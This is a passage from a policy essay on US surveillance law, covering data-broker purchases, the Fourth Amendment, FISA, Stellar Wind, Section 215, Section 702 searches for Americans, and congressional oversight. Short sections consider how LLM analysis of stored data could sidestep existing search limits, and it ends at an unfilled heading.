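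Resch reports Laperruque's reply to the consent argument, which is that police could not pay a landlord for a spare key and walk into a tenant's home. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that landlords cannot consent to a search on their tenants' behalf, so the dispute is partly about whether an app company is more like a roommate or a landlord. Kagan described Location History as a journal that users consult and can edit, which makes Google look like a landlord. Brokers' data fits that description less well, because phone owners never see it and brokers don't keep it for them. But the Court protected the cell tower records in Carpenter, which phone owners never saw either.

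Tokson (2024) argues that phone data remains private in practice, so the government violates the Fourth Amendment by buying it. He adds that apps' permission screens are often misleading and typically do not mention that the data will be sold. This is a good answer to the claim that users agreed to the sale, but a weaker one to Kerr, who relies on the company's consent.

Chatrie strengthens the case for requiring a warrant. If the police conduct a search by demanding records of two hours of someone's movements, it is hard to explain why buying two years of those records is not a search. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory for defense lawyers, suggests that the ruling could limit access through data brokers. Kerr's view is still a reasonable reading of the older consent cases, but he wrote in a 2021 essay for the Hoover Institution that "a sea change" in how often the government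 can buy detailed records might someday justify a stricter rule.

Even if courts ruled that buying data is a search, the military might not need a warrant. The amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, and courts usually require a warrant when officials are looking for evidence of a crime. They have often exempted foreign intelligence work from that rule. The Army would find it harder to justify buying data without a warrant to watch a domestic protest group, because the Keith ruling requires a warrant to wiretap such groups.

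Courts rarely get to rule on the government's data purchases. According to the law review article *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, agencies work hard to keep their purchases out of court documents, and some vendors' contracts forbid agencies from mentioning the data in legal proceedings.

### What the military has bought

Much of the public evidence about military purchases comes from journalists and from Senator Wyden's questions. In November 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that the US Special Operations Command had bought access to Locate X, a tool that shows location data from ordinary phone apps. The command said it used the tool to support operations overseas.

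In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it paid for another agency to buy smartphone location data. The data mixed American and foreign phones, and the agency moved the American locations into a separate database. Its staff needed special permission to search that database, and had received it five times in two and a half years. That is reassuringly few, but the agency had set the requirement itself and could have changed it. The agency also said it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant for purchases.

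The NSA buys netflow, records of internet traffic that show which addresses connected, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not what anyone wrote. Netflow can still be sensitive, because it may show that someone at a particular address visited the website of a suicide hotline or an abortion clinic. In a December 2023 letter that Senator Ron Wyden made public the next month, the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, confirmed that the purchases included connections entirely inside the United States. He said the agency did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country. Motherboard reported in 2022 that the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had together paid at least $3.5 million for Augury, a tool for searching such records.

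Civilian agencies have bought data more openly. DHS alone has spent millions of dollars on phone location data, according to *End-Running Warrants*, another law review article. The ACLU obtained spreadsheets that Customs and Border Protection, a DHS agency, had bought from the broker Venntel. They contained hundreds of thousands of location points, a small fraction of what the agency could get.

The director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, asked a panel of advisers to study such purchases. The panel reported in January 2022, and Haines's office released the report in June 2023. The panel warned that purchased data could identify everyone who attended a protest, and it recommended that the agencies catalog what they were buying, which suggests that nobody had a full list. Outside the Beltway's *The 4th Amendment in a Zero Privacy World* quotes a press account of the report that says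 the government believed it could track the phones of "millions of Americans" without a warrant if it paid for the data.

### What the 2024 framework leaves to each agency

In May 2024 the office of Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, issued a policy framework for commercially available information, meaning data that anyone can buy. The framework sets stricter rules for sensitive data, which includes large collections of personal information about Americans and data that reveals their patterns of life or their exercise of constitutional rights. An agency that wants such data must document why it needs it and where it came from, weigh the privacy risks, restrict who can use it, and report on it to the director's office.

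Under the framework, each agency decides whether a collection is sensitive, whether its need outweighs the harm, and which safeguards are enough. The framework does not require a judge's approval or cap the number of people whose data an agency may buy. It covers the 18 members of the intelligence community, which do not include the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, one of the Augury buyers. A later director can withdraw it.

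The framework would have improved on the informal arrangements of 2020 because it requires a written justification that an inspector general can check. But an agency could follow every step and still buy records of the movements of most of the population.

### Two bills to require a warrant

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed the gap in the 1986 law by barring agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in favor, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Spying Fight, House Passes Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*. The Senate never voted on it, and it expired at the end of that Congress. A year earlier, the House had added a similar ban on Defense Department purchases to the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

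The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill because foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data. This is a fair objection if an analyst needs the data to find foreign spies. But a foreign government cannot arrest an American or send troops into an American city, so the records are more dangerous to protesters when their own government has them. Congress could also restrict sales of the data to all buyers.

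The ban returned in the U.S. Congress' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), which would have extended Section 702 for four years and added new limits to it. The 2024 bill covered intelligence agencies as well as the police, but the heading of the 2026 provision refers only to purchases by federal law enforcement. If the provision's definitions are that narrow, the NSA and the Army's intelligence units could keep buying data.

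Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the House instead voted 235 to 191 to extend Section 702 for three years, without requiring a warrant to search the data for information about Americans. The Senate blocked that bill. Free Press' *House Blocks Extension of Section 702 Spying Powers* (2026) reports that on June 11, 19 House Republicans joined 199 Democrats to stop a further extension, and the law lapsed the next day. Resch found that Congress had enacted none of the proposed limits on purchases by then. Another proposal, the SAFE Act, would also have ended warrantless data purchases. In a speech supporting the act, published by the U.S. Congress in 2026, a senator cited reports that DHS had used purchased data to track protesters in real time.

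### Could analysis alone be a search?

Suppose the Army has no phone location records, but has card payments bought from a broker, public posts, and license plates that agents wrote down in the street. An analyst asks an LLM where the nurse spent each evening last month, and the model infers most of the answer from restaurant payments, photographs and replies to friends. The result looks much like the record that the police obtained in Chatrie, but the Army obtained every input lawfully and none came from tracking a phone.

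The best precedent for calling this a search is Kyllo v. United States (2001), in which agents on a public street used a thermal imager to measure the heat coming off a house. The government's defenders argued that the agents had only drawn an inference about what was inside. The Court rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search," and Roberts repeated that phrase in Carpenter. But in both cases officials had first used a new technology to gather the information. The decisions show that the government cannot excuse such gathering on the ground that it still had to interpret the results, but they do not show that interpretation alone is a search.

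The government does not always have a right to examine something it lawfully holds. In Riley v. California (2014), the Court held that police who seize a phone during an arrest generally need a warrant to look through it. A federal appeals court has applied similar reasoning to searches of stored Section 702 messages. In Chatrie, Gorsuch came closest to saying this about data when he wrote that the government searched Chatrie's records again when it examined them for itself. But his argument depends on the records being Chatrie's property, and the nurse does not own the Army's notes about license plates.

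There are also strong reasons not to treat analysis as a search. Detectives have always drawn conclusions from what they lawfully know without needing a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Boston held that comparing a lawfully obtained DNA profile with others in a database was not a new search. Kagan's opinion also repeats an old rule that a search is lawful or unlawful from the start, whatever it finds. That rule is hard to apply to AI analysis, because nobody knows what a combination of records will reveal until the model has analyzed them.

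A court could avoid that difficulty by judging the analyst's question instead of the model's answer. An analyst who asks for a month of someone's movements is asking for what Chatrie protects, whichever records the model uses. The rule would be workable when the analyst names a person and asks about something the Fourth Amendment already covers. It would not work well for a question like "Who is organizing the protest?", which names nobody and is about something a person could learn by attending meetings.

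Under current law, a court would probably hold that the Army had not searched the nurse. A ban on purchases would not change that result for records an agency already held or had gathered in other ways. Congress could instead require agencies to get a warrant before reconstructing an American's movements, whether they buy location records or use a model to work out the movements.

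## Did a secret court and a statute keep the NSA within limits?

An Army unit can buy records on civilians, but the NSA gets much of its data by interception. Since 1978, Congress has required a judge's approval for most interception inside the United States, a requirement that grew out of a case about a bombing.

### From the 1972 ruling to FISA

In 1968 someone dynamited a CIA recruiting office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Prosecutors charged three radicals, then admitted that the government had overheard one of them, Lawrence Plamondon, on a wiretap that Attorney General John Mitchell had approved without a warrant. Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to hand over the recordings, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court.

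The government argued that domestic security was too complex for judges to assess and that applying to them for wiretap warrants would risk leaks. Justice Lewis Powell rejected both arguments in the Keith case in June 1972. He reasoned that judges regularly handle complex and sensitive matters, and that the officials running an investigation should not be the only ones to decide whether it is justified. Lawful dissenters, he wrote, should not have to live in "dread of subjection to an unchecked surveillance power." No justice dissented. Rehnquist took no part, but a week later he voted in Laird v. Tatum, in which the Court rejected a lawsuit by people whom the Army had watched by means other than wiretapping.

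Powell left open whether the president needed a warrant to wiretap foreign powers and their agents, and several appeals courts later decided that he did not. Congress took up that question after the Church Committee described the NSA's telegram program and watch list, and passed FISA in 1978. Under its original procedure, which still applies, the government needs a separate order for each target. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) sets out most of the steps:

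1. A federal officer writes an application that identifies or describes the target, swears to the supporting facts, and says what information the government wants and for how long. It also proposes minimization rules.
2. The attorney general approves the application.
3. One of the FISA court's 11 judges, whom the chief justice chooses from the federal trial courts, reads it. No lawyer for the target takes part.
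4. The judge decides whether there is probable cause (a reasonable basis in the facts) to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or account in question. Speech and association that the First Amendment protects cannot be the only reason for treating an American as an agent.
5. If the judge signs the order, the phone or internet company must help. An order against an American generally lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

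According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the government had 606 targets under individual orders in 2025, and 49 of them were U.S. persons. Before FISA, the NSA's civil disturbance list named about 1,200 Americans and no judge ever saw it, so FISA changed a great deal in this respect.

Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it rejected only 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. The court's presiding judge answered in 2013 that, over three months, judges had insisted on substantial changes to about a quarter of the government's requests. The public cannot easily check that claim. Judge James Boasberg, who later presided over the court, told Law360 that he simply signed the ordinary requests he approved, which left little to publish. The court does sometimes refuse requests, as in January 2025,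 when it turned down an FBI request to use a classified technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause about each place it wanted to monitor.

A more serious problem is that the judge hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. Four judges had approved those applications, and none could have known what the FBI had left out. Congress responded in 2024 by requiring applicants to certify that they had included information that might clear the target.

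### Stellar Wind

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to bypass the court. Under the program, code-named Stellar Wind, the NSA listened to calls and read emails when one party was abroad and it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. It also collected bulk metadata on Americans' phone calls and internet messages.

Congress had made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance. John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argued that Congress could not limit the president's power to detect attacks in wartime. Hardly anyone could challenge his argument, because the White House would not let even the NSA's lawyers read it.

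Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in 2003, concluded that Yoo had described the program inaccurately and that parts of it had no sound legal basis, above all the bulk collection of internet metadata. In March 2004 the program came up for one of its regular renewals while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care. His deputy, James Comey, refused to sign. Two of the president's senior aides went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask for his signature, but he also refused.

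Bush renewed the program anyway. He added a statement that the NSA "acquired" metadata only when it searched for and retrieved it, much as the Defense Department then defined collection. Comey and others, including FBI director Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and Bush gave way on the internet metadata. The NSA stopped collecting it for a few months, until the FISA court's presiding judge approved the collection in July 2004 under a part of FISA written for devices that record dialed numbers.

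*The New York Times* exposed the wiretapping in December 2005. The government then brought the rest of Stellar Wind under the court's authority, starting with phone records in May 2006 and finishing with the contents of calls and emails in January 2007. People who sued over the surveillance had little success, because they could not prove that the NSA had overheard them. Congress later gave immunity from lawsuits to the phone companies that had helped.

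FISA did not prevent Stellar Wind, and executive branch lawyers, acting in secret, forced the one change in 2004. Moving the program to the court made it lawful, or at least gave it a judge's approval, but did not make it much smaller. The program had also produced little. The FBI reviewed a sample of the tips it received from 2001 to 2004 and found that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist. It then reviewed every tip from the warrantless wiretaps between August 2004 and January 2006 and found that none had been useful.

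### How "relevant" came to mean every call

Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA court for "any tangible things," such as a hotel's guest list, for a terrorism or spying investigation. In 2006 Congress amended the law to require that the items be relevant to an authorized investigation, and its members believed this tightened it.

The government told the court that almost all domestic call records were relevant because terrorists' calls were among them and analysts could find the links between callers only with the complete set. The court agreed in May 2006, and phone companies began sending the NSA daily records of which numbers called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. More than a dozen judges renewed the order, roughly every 90 days. None published an explanation of why the records were relevant until August 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked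 one of the orders.

The judges relied on limits on searching. An analyst could start only from a number that one of 22 NSA officials had approved, after finding reasonable suspicion of a tie to a terrorist group. The analyst could then look at that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 75 contacts, one approved number would lead to:

75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575 numbers

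In 2012, the NSA started its searches from about 300 phone numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board estimated that one year's results could include more than 120 million numbers. This is an upper limit because many people share contacts. Once a number was in the results, analysts could search for it again without having to show any grounds for suspicion.

The limits also failed for almost three years. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that NSA software had been automatically comparing each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had been approved. No single person at the NSA had fully understood how the system worked. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the court's main safeguard had "never functioned effectively," and for several months he made the NSA ask the court before each search. He treated the comparison as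 a violation even though no analyst had typed in the numbers, which makes the case a useful precedent for AI.

In January 2014 the privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent about $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him without them. Three of the five members also concluded that the program was illegal. The other two thought the court's reading of the statute was reasonable and saw value in being able to rule out a domestic connection quickly after an attack abroad.

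In the ACLU's case, the federal appeals court in New York agreed with the majority in May 2015, reasoning that Congress could not have meant "relevant" to cover everything the government might someday find useful. That June, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the program. Under the act, the phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific term, such as a phone number. The act also let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases.

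Under the smaller program, the NSA collected 151 million call records in 2016 from orders for 42 targets. In 2018 it began deleting everything it had collected since 2015 because the companies had sent records it had no right to receive, and it ended the program soon after. Section 215 expired in March 2020, but the FBI can still use it for investigations that began earlier. The number of separate identifiers in the information collected this way rose from 63,260 in 2024 to 268,369 in 2025. The American Prospect (2026) quotes Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favors tighter limits, who finds the growth in this remaining use suspicious.

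The government's relevance argument gets stronger as software improves. In 2006 officials had to persuade a judge that analysts needed every call record to find a few connections. With an LLM, they could plausibly make the same argument about bank records, medical claims or emails. The 2015 law blocks this argument when the government demands business records under FISA, but not when an agency buys them.

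### Section 702

By the mid-2000s, two foreigners writing to each other from Pakistan and Yemen might be using an American email service. The government could intercept their messages abroad without a judge's approval, but it needed a FISA order to collect them from a server in California. Congress created Section 702 in 2008 to remove that requirement.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court a certification, which describes the kinds of foreign intelligence they want and the rules for targeting, minimizing and searching. The court approves the certification and the rules but not the individual targets, which the NSA chooses. The NSA must reasonably believe that each target is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. Targets don't have to be suspected of anything, and the definition of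 foreign intelligence extends to the conduct of foreign affairs. The Justice Department reviews every targeting decision afterward.

ODNI stresses that this is not bulk collection, which is correct by the usual definition. But the NSA also obtains the messages that anyone sends to a target, and the government has never published an estimate of how many Americans that includes. In 2014 *The Washington Post* analyzed a large set of intercepted conversations that Snowden had provided and found that nine out of ten account holders were not targets. Nearly half of the files contained details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans.

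The court has caught the NSA exceeding its limits, although usually after the government reported the problem. In 2011 the NSA disclosed that its taps on internet cables also collected up to 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. Judge John Bates held part of the collection unconstitutional and noted that this was the third time in under three years that the government had substantially misdescribed a major program. The NSA then changed its methods. In 2017 it stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, after the court learned that NSA analysts had improperly searched that material for information about Americans.

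### Searching for Americans

The government can't use Section 702 to target an American. But once it has an American's messages, the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center can search for that person by name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Each agency searches only the data it holds, and the FBI receives data on about 3 percent of Section 702 targets.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
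|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms for Americans, FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms for Americans, other three agencies | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches for Americans in metadata alone | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The FBI's count of searches for 2022 was 119,383, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet. The count for 2021 was about 3 million, but it used an older method that included repeated searches. More than half of the 2021 searches came from an investigation into attempts to hack critical infrastructure.

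With limited exceptions, a search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. FBI employees broke this rule on a large scale. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. The people they searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters, suspects in the Capitol attack of January 6, 2021, journalists and crime victims. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign in a single batch. Agents could search for thousands of people at once by giving one reason for all of them, which was often poor.

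Congress changed the rules in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. FBI employees must now write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before searching the collected data for an American. The Justice Department audits every such search within 180 days. FBI employees may no longer search solely to find evidence of a crime, except to meet a duty to disclose evidence in litigation or to protect someone's life. Congress also expanded the program by letting agencies collect information on the international drug trade and requiring more kinds of businesses to help. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the new definition of those businesses covers a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations.

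The government reports that 98.9 percent of the FBI's reviewed searches now follow the rules, but both this figure and the drop in searches are uncertain. In August 2024, Justice Department auditors found an FBI filtering tool that let agents pick out Americans from the results of earlier searches. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), nobody approved, counted or audited these searches. The FBI shut the tool down in early 2025. On March 17, 2026, the FISA court reportedly ruled that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA were using similar tools and ordered the agencies to rebuild them.

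That opinion is still secret. Senator Ron Wyden, who has read it, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review important opinions for release. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the deadline had passed, and EPIC sued for the opinion on November 24. The government may be right that most agents now follow the rules, but the public can't know how many searches are missing from the figures.

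### Does a search need a warrant?

Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident living in New York, was arrested in 2011 on his way to Pakistan and pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists. Prosecutors revealed only after his sentencing that some of their evidence came from surveillance under Section 702. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that the government may collect an American's messages with a foreign target without a warrant. But it thought that searching the stored messages for information about an American was a separate event that had to be reasonable in itself, and it sent the case back to the trial court.

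In 2025 the trial judge ruled that such searches generally need a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The government relied on a foreign intelligence exception that lets it skip the warrant if getting one would hinder an urgent investigation. The judge pointed out that agents had searched for Hasbajrami over many months and could easily have asked for a warrant. The evidence still stood because agents in 2011 had followed rules that the FISA court had approved. No federal court had required a warrant for these searches before, and the FISA court had held in 2024 that none was needed. The case was back before the appeals court in March 2026.

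*Section 702*, a paper from the Washington research group CSIS, compares searches for Americans' messages to an FBI agent asking the tax agency for a suspect's returns, which the government already lawfully holds. The comparison leaves out how the government got the messages. Taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government, but the government has an American's emails because it was targeting someone else, under a standard it could not have used to target the American. The strongest argument against requiring a warrant is practical. ODNI explains that analysts often search for an American as a first step in assessing a threat, before they have enough evidence to persuade a judge.

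### The government's case for the program

In January 2014, the privacy board reported that the bulk phone records had been almost useless. That July, it reported that surveillance under Section 702 had been valuable. It counted about 30 cases in which the program had first revealed a terrorist or a plot, and well over 100 arrests. In 2009, the NSA was watching the email account of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when a man wrote to ask about mixing explosives. The man was Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway, and the FBI stopped him.

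The government's recent figures are broader:

- More than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).
- Section 702 contributes to 95 percent of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats, 77 percent on Russia, 77 percent on Iran and 53 percent on China.
- In 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person it was searching for, such as a possible target of foreign hackers.

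Officials also argue that individual orders could not replace the program, because the FISA court would have to consider almost 350,000 targets instead of about 600. Many would not qualify, because a person can have useful information without being a foreign power's agent. Searching for Americans can also clear people. In ODNI's example, analysts use one search to rule out a traveler whose name resembles a terrorist's, instead of opening an investigation. In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director wrote to Congress that further delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad.

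This is a strong case for collecting foreigners' messages, but a much weaker one for letting agencies search them for Americans without a warrant. The percentages measure how often Section 702 material appears in reports, not how often a search for an American made the difference, and in the Zazi case the NSA started with the courier. In 2023 the privacy board recommended, by three votes to two, that such searches require the FISA court's approval. The workload would be considerable, since the FBI alone used 7,413 search terms in 2025. But people the FBI is trying to protect could consent to searches, and some bills in Congress would require a warrant only to open the results, so agents wouldn't have to apply for one when a search finds nothing.

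### The lapse and the fight over renewal

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, partly because President Trump had put Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, in temporary charge of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which reduced Democratic support for the law.

The collection hasn't stopped. The FISA court approved it for a year on March 17, 2026, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as March 17, 2027. Until then, companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target.

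In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reported a plan to add the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes over in January. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law now. Wyden wants a warrant requirement first, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. More than 25 civil liberties groups objected on November 12 to using the defense bill. Negotiators had not decided whether to do so by November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and the question still appeared open on December 4.

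If Congress does nothing, the president might respond with an executive order. On June 6, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft one, if necessary, "to remedy the gap left by the lapse." A president who authorized such surveillance of messages on American servers without the court would be repeating the central legal claim of Stellar Wind.

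### When a model reads the whole store

Anthropic has reportedly agreed to let the NSA use its models on material collected under FISA, so it matters how the limits work when software reads it. Most of those limits apply when a person makes a particular choice.

| Limit | What brings it into play | If a model reads everything already stored |
|---|---|---|
| Individual FISA order | Choosing someone to wiretap | Does not apply, because there is no new wiretap |
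| Section 702 targeting rules | Choosing a foreigner's account | Do not apply to reading |
| Approval, written reasons and audits | Searching with a term that identifies an American | Apply only if the analyst or the model uses such a term |
| "Reasonably likely" rule | Any search | Applies, but a broad question about a foreign threat may pass |
| Masking of names | Sending out a report | Applies, although a reader with a model may work out the name |

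When General Yarborough asked the NSA in 1967 about foreign influence on American peace groups, the agency needed a list of names to search for. An analyst today could ask a model the same question almost word for word. It names nobody and concerns foreign powers. The model could read every stored message between a target and an American, then return a list of activists. No lawyer would have approved the activists' names beforehand, and the yearly count of searches for Americans would not change.

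The "reasonably likely" rule would be the main obstacle to Yarborough's request. As ODNI describes it, an analyst needs a specific factual basis for expecting a search to return foreign intelligence, and must avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. Yarborough had no such basis, so a careful reviewer would reject his request. But the rules require a reviewer to approve a search in advance mainly when it is for an American, so a careless analyst might get the answer before anyone reviewed the request.

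The filtering tools raise much the same problem, since agents were choosing Americans from a list rather than typing in their names. The court reportedly insisted that the search rules apply anyway, as Walton had in 2009, so it might well apply them to a model too. Nobody outside the government can tell until the opinion is public. Goitein wants Congress to define a query as any search meant to find information about an American, however the software retrieves it. That would cover the filtering tools, but an analyst could still say that the question was about a foreign government.

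A rule that applied to the software's answers would be harder to avoid. The software could hide the identity of any American it found, record which messages it had read, and reveal the name only after an official approved a written reason or a judge issued a warrant. But if a model looked up just one American correspondent for each foreign target, it would make about 350,000 searches, 47 times the FBI's total for 2025. Officials could not seriously review that many requests, so the rule would force analysts to ask narrower questions. When the software did not know whether someone was American, it would have to guess, as analysts already do.

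The FISA court could demand such a rule without waiting for Congress, as long as it has a certification to approve. In February 2025 it refused to approve the drug certification until the NSA and the CIA had tightened their rules on Americans' information. If Section 702 is not renewed, the court will lose that leverage in March 2027, but the agencies will still have the messages they have already collected. The Congressional Research Service thinks the agencies would then probably need individual orders to search those messages using an American's name. It is much less clear what authorization they would need before having a model read all of the messages.

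## Can Congress, watchdogs and whistleblowers find out?

In Laird v. Tatum, Chief Justice Burger left it to Congress to decide how much the Army needed to know about civilians, but Congress could do that only if it knew what the Army had collected. Senator Ervin had spent more than two years trying to find out. The Defense Department cleared his staff's report for publication in late June 1972, within days of the Court's ruling.

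### How Ervin got the Army's records

Ervin's inquiry began partly by chance. According to Baskir, an English neighbor of one of Ervin's staff was taking citizenship classes and asked how Pyle's article fit with what the classes taught. In January 1970 Ervin sent the Army a list of 16 questions. Other members of Congress wrote too, and the Army sent them all, including Ervin, the same long, reassuring letter. Most dropped the matter. Ervin's staff had been talking to Pyle, so they could see how little the letter explained. It gave no details on any of the 16 questions. Two days after it arrived, Ervin wrote back to thank the Army for its "interim reply."

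By the fall the staff still did not know how large the program was, and Ervin canceled planned hearings because he was too busy. John O'Brien's letter about the Evanston office revived Ervin's inquiry in December. Before Ervin made the letter public, his staff had Pyle and a reporter question O'Brien for 36 hours. Secretary of the Army Stanley Resor then denied that the Army had ever investigated the political activities of Adlai Stevenson III or two other Illinois politicians O'Brien had named. Resor was relying on a three-day inquiry in which the Army had questioned only O'Brien's superiors. Two months later the Army admitted that it had a file on Stevenson.

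The subcommittee got many of its documents with the help of William Rehnquist, who later voted against the Army's targets in Laird v. Tatum. Testifying for the Justice Department in 1971, he mentioned that he had copies of the Army's files for the lawsuit. Ervin asked for them and received a stack more than four feet high. The Defense Department was much less helpful with the rest, as Baskir and the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights describe:

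| What Ervin wanted | What he got |
|---|---|
| Code books for the Fort Holabird computer | The Army said in April 1971 that they no longer existed, and the department delivered them in January 1972 |
| Code books for the computers at Fort Monroe, Fort Hood, the Strike Command and the Pentagon war room | Nothing |
| The Fort Holabird incident file | Nine pages, on five people |
| The Strike Command's file on people | One page |
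| Testimony from the intelligence generals | A refusal |

Baskir thought agencies seldom refuse Congress outright, because that might provoke a senator into acting, and instead ignore letters and argue over details until the legislators run out of time. J. Fred Buzhardt, the Defense Department's general counsel, once invited the staff to read an Army investigative report in his office. He told them stories for three hours, and they never read it. In April 1971 Ervin had his staff draft subpoenas, but decided too few senators would support them.

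In May 1971 the staff asked the department to declassify their own report. Buzhardt refused, arguing among other things that publication would invade the privacy of the people the Army had watched. That fall Ervin threatened to ask the Senate for subpoenas, which led to the January delivery, but the department still did not clear the report. In the spring he sent Secretary of Defense Laird a resolution under which the Senate would declare the material unclassified, and gave him a week. Within that week, a department lawyer read the report and found nothing in it that endangered national security. This took an hour and a quarter by Baskir's recollection and an hour and a half according to the staff report.

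Congress did find out, but it needed more than its formal powers. Reporters tracked down former agents. A soldier working in the Pentagon office that dealt with Ervin's inquiry secretly kept its staff informed through the first half of 1971. Without such help, Ervin would probably have known little more than the members of Congress who had accepted the Army's letter.

### What Congress built after 1976

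The Senate and House intelligence committees, created in 1976 and 1977, gave Congress a regular way to see classified programs. A 1980 law requires agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed," including about illegal activities. The committees also write the yearly bills that authorize intelligence spending. But presidents can limit notice of covert operations to eight congressional leaders.

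Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Defense Department has had one under the Inspector General Act since 1982. The department's inspector general can subpoena documents, but the secretary of defense can stop an inquiry into intelligence matters to protect national security. The secretary must then explain the decision to Congress. Since 2014, the NSA's inspector general has needed Senate confirmation.

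The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board began in 2004 as part of the White House, and Congress made it independent in 2007. It has five seats, and no more than three can go to members of the same party. Its members can read classified records and publish what they find, but they cannot order an agency to do anything.

Oversight worked well in an audit of national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to examine their use. The auditors reported in 2007 that the FBI had made more than 143,000 requests in three years. They checked 77 investigative files and found unreported possible violations in 17 of them. They also found that agents had obtained phone records with more than 700 letters claiming an emergency, often when there was none. The FBI banned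 those letters. Nobody had to leak anything, because Congress had told the auditors what to look for and required a report.

Congressional oversight worked badly for the phone records that the NSA had been collecting in bulk since 2001. On March 12, 2013, Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier and afterward gave him a chance to correct the answer, but Clapper did not. Wyden knew from his work on the intelligence committee that the answer was false, but he could not say so without revealing classified information. Snowden's disclosures began that June. Clapper first called his answer the "least untruthful" one he could give, and later apologized, saying he had forgotten about the phone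 records.

The committee members knew about the program but could do little with that knowledge. Other members of Congress often knew less. Before the House voted in 2011 to extend the law behind the program, its intelligence committee did not share a classified description that the Justice Department had written for all members.

In its 1976 resolution, the Senate gave its committee a way around this problem that resembles Ervin's threat. The committee can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to overrule a president. Wyden is now in much the same position as in 2013, because he has read the FISA court's March 2026 opinion on the agencies' search tools and cannot describe it in public. Unlike Ervin, he can point to a legal deadline for release, but the opinion was 72 days overdue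 when EPIC sued for it (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The law sets no penalty for missing the deadline, whereas Ervin's resolution would have taken the decision about release away from the department.

Congress can also put an expiration date on a surveillance law, which forces the agencies to justify renewing it. This gives members leverage, as the lapse of Section 702 showed, but not over programs that rely on presidential orders or purchased data.

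### The watchdogs in 2026

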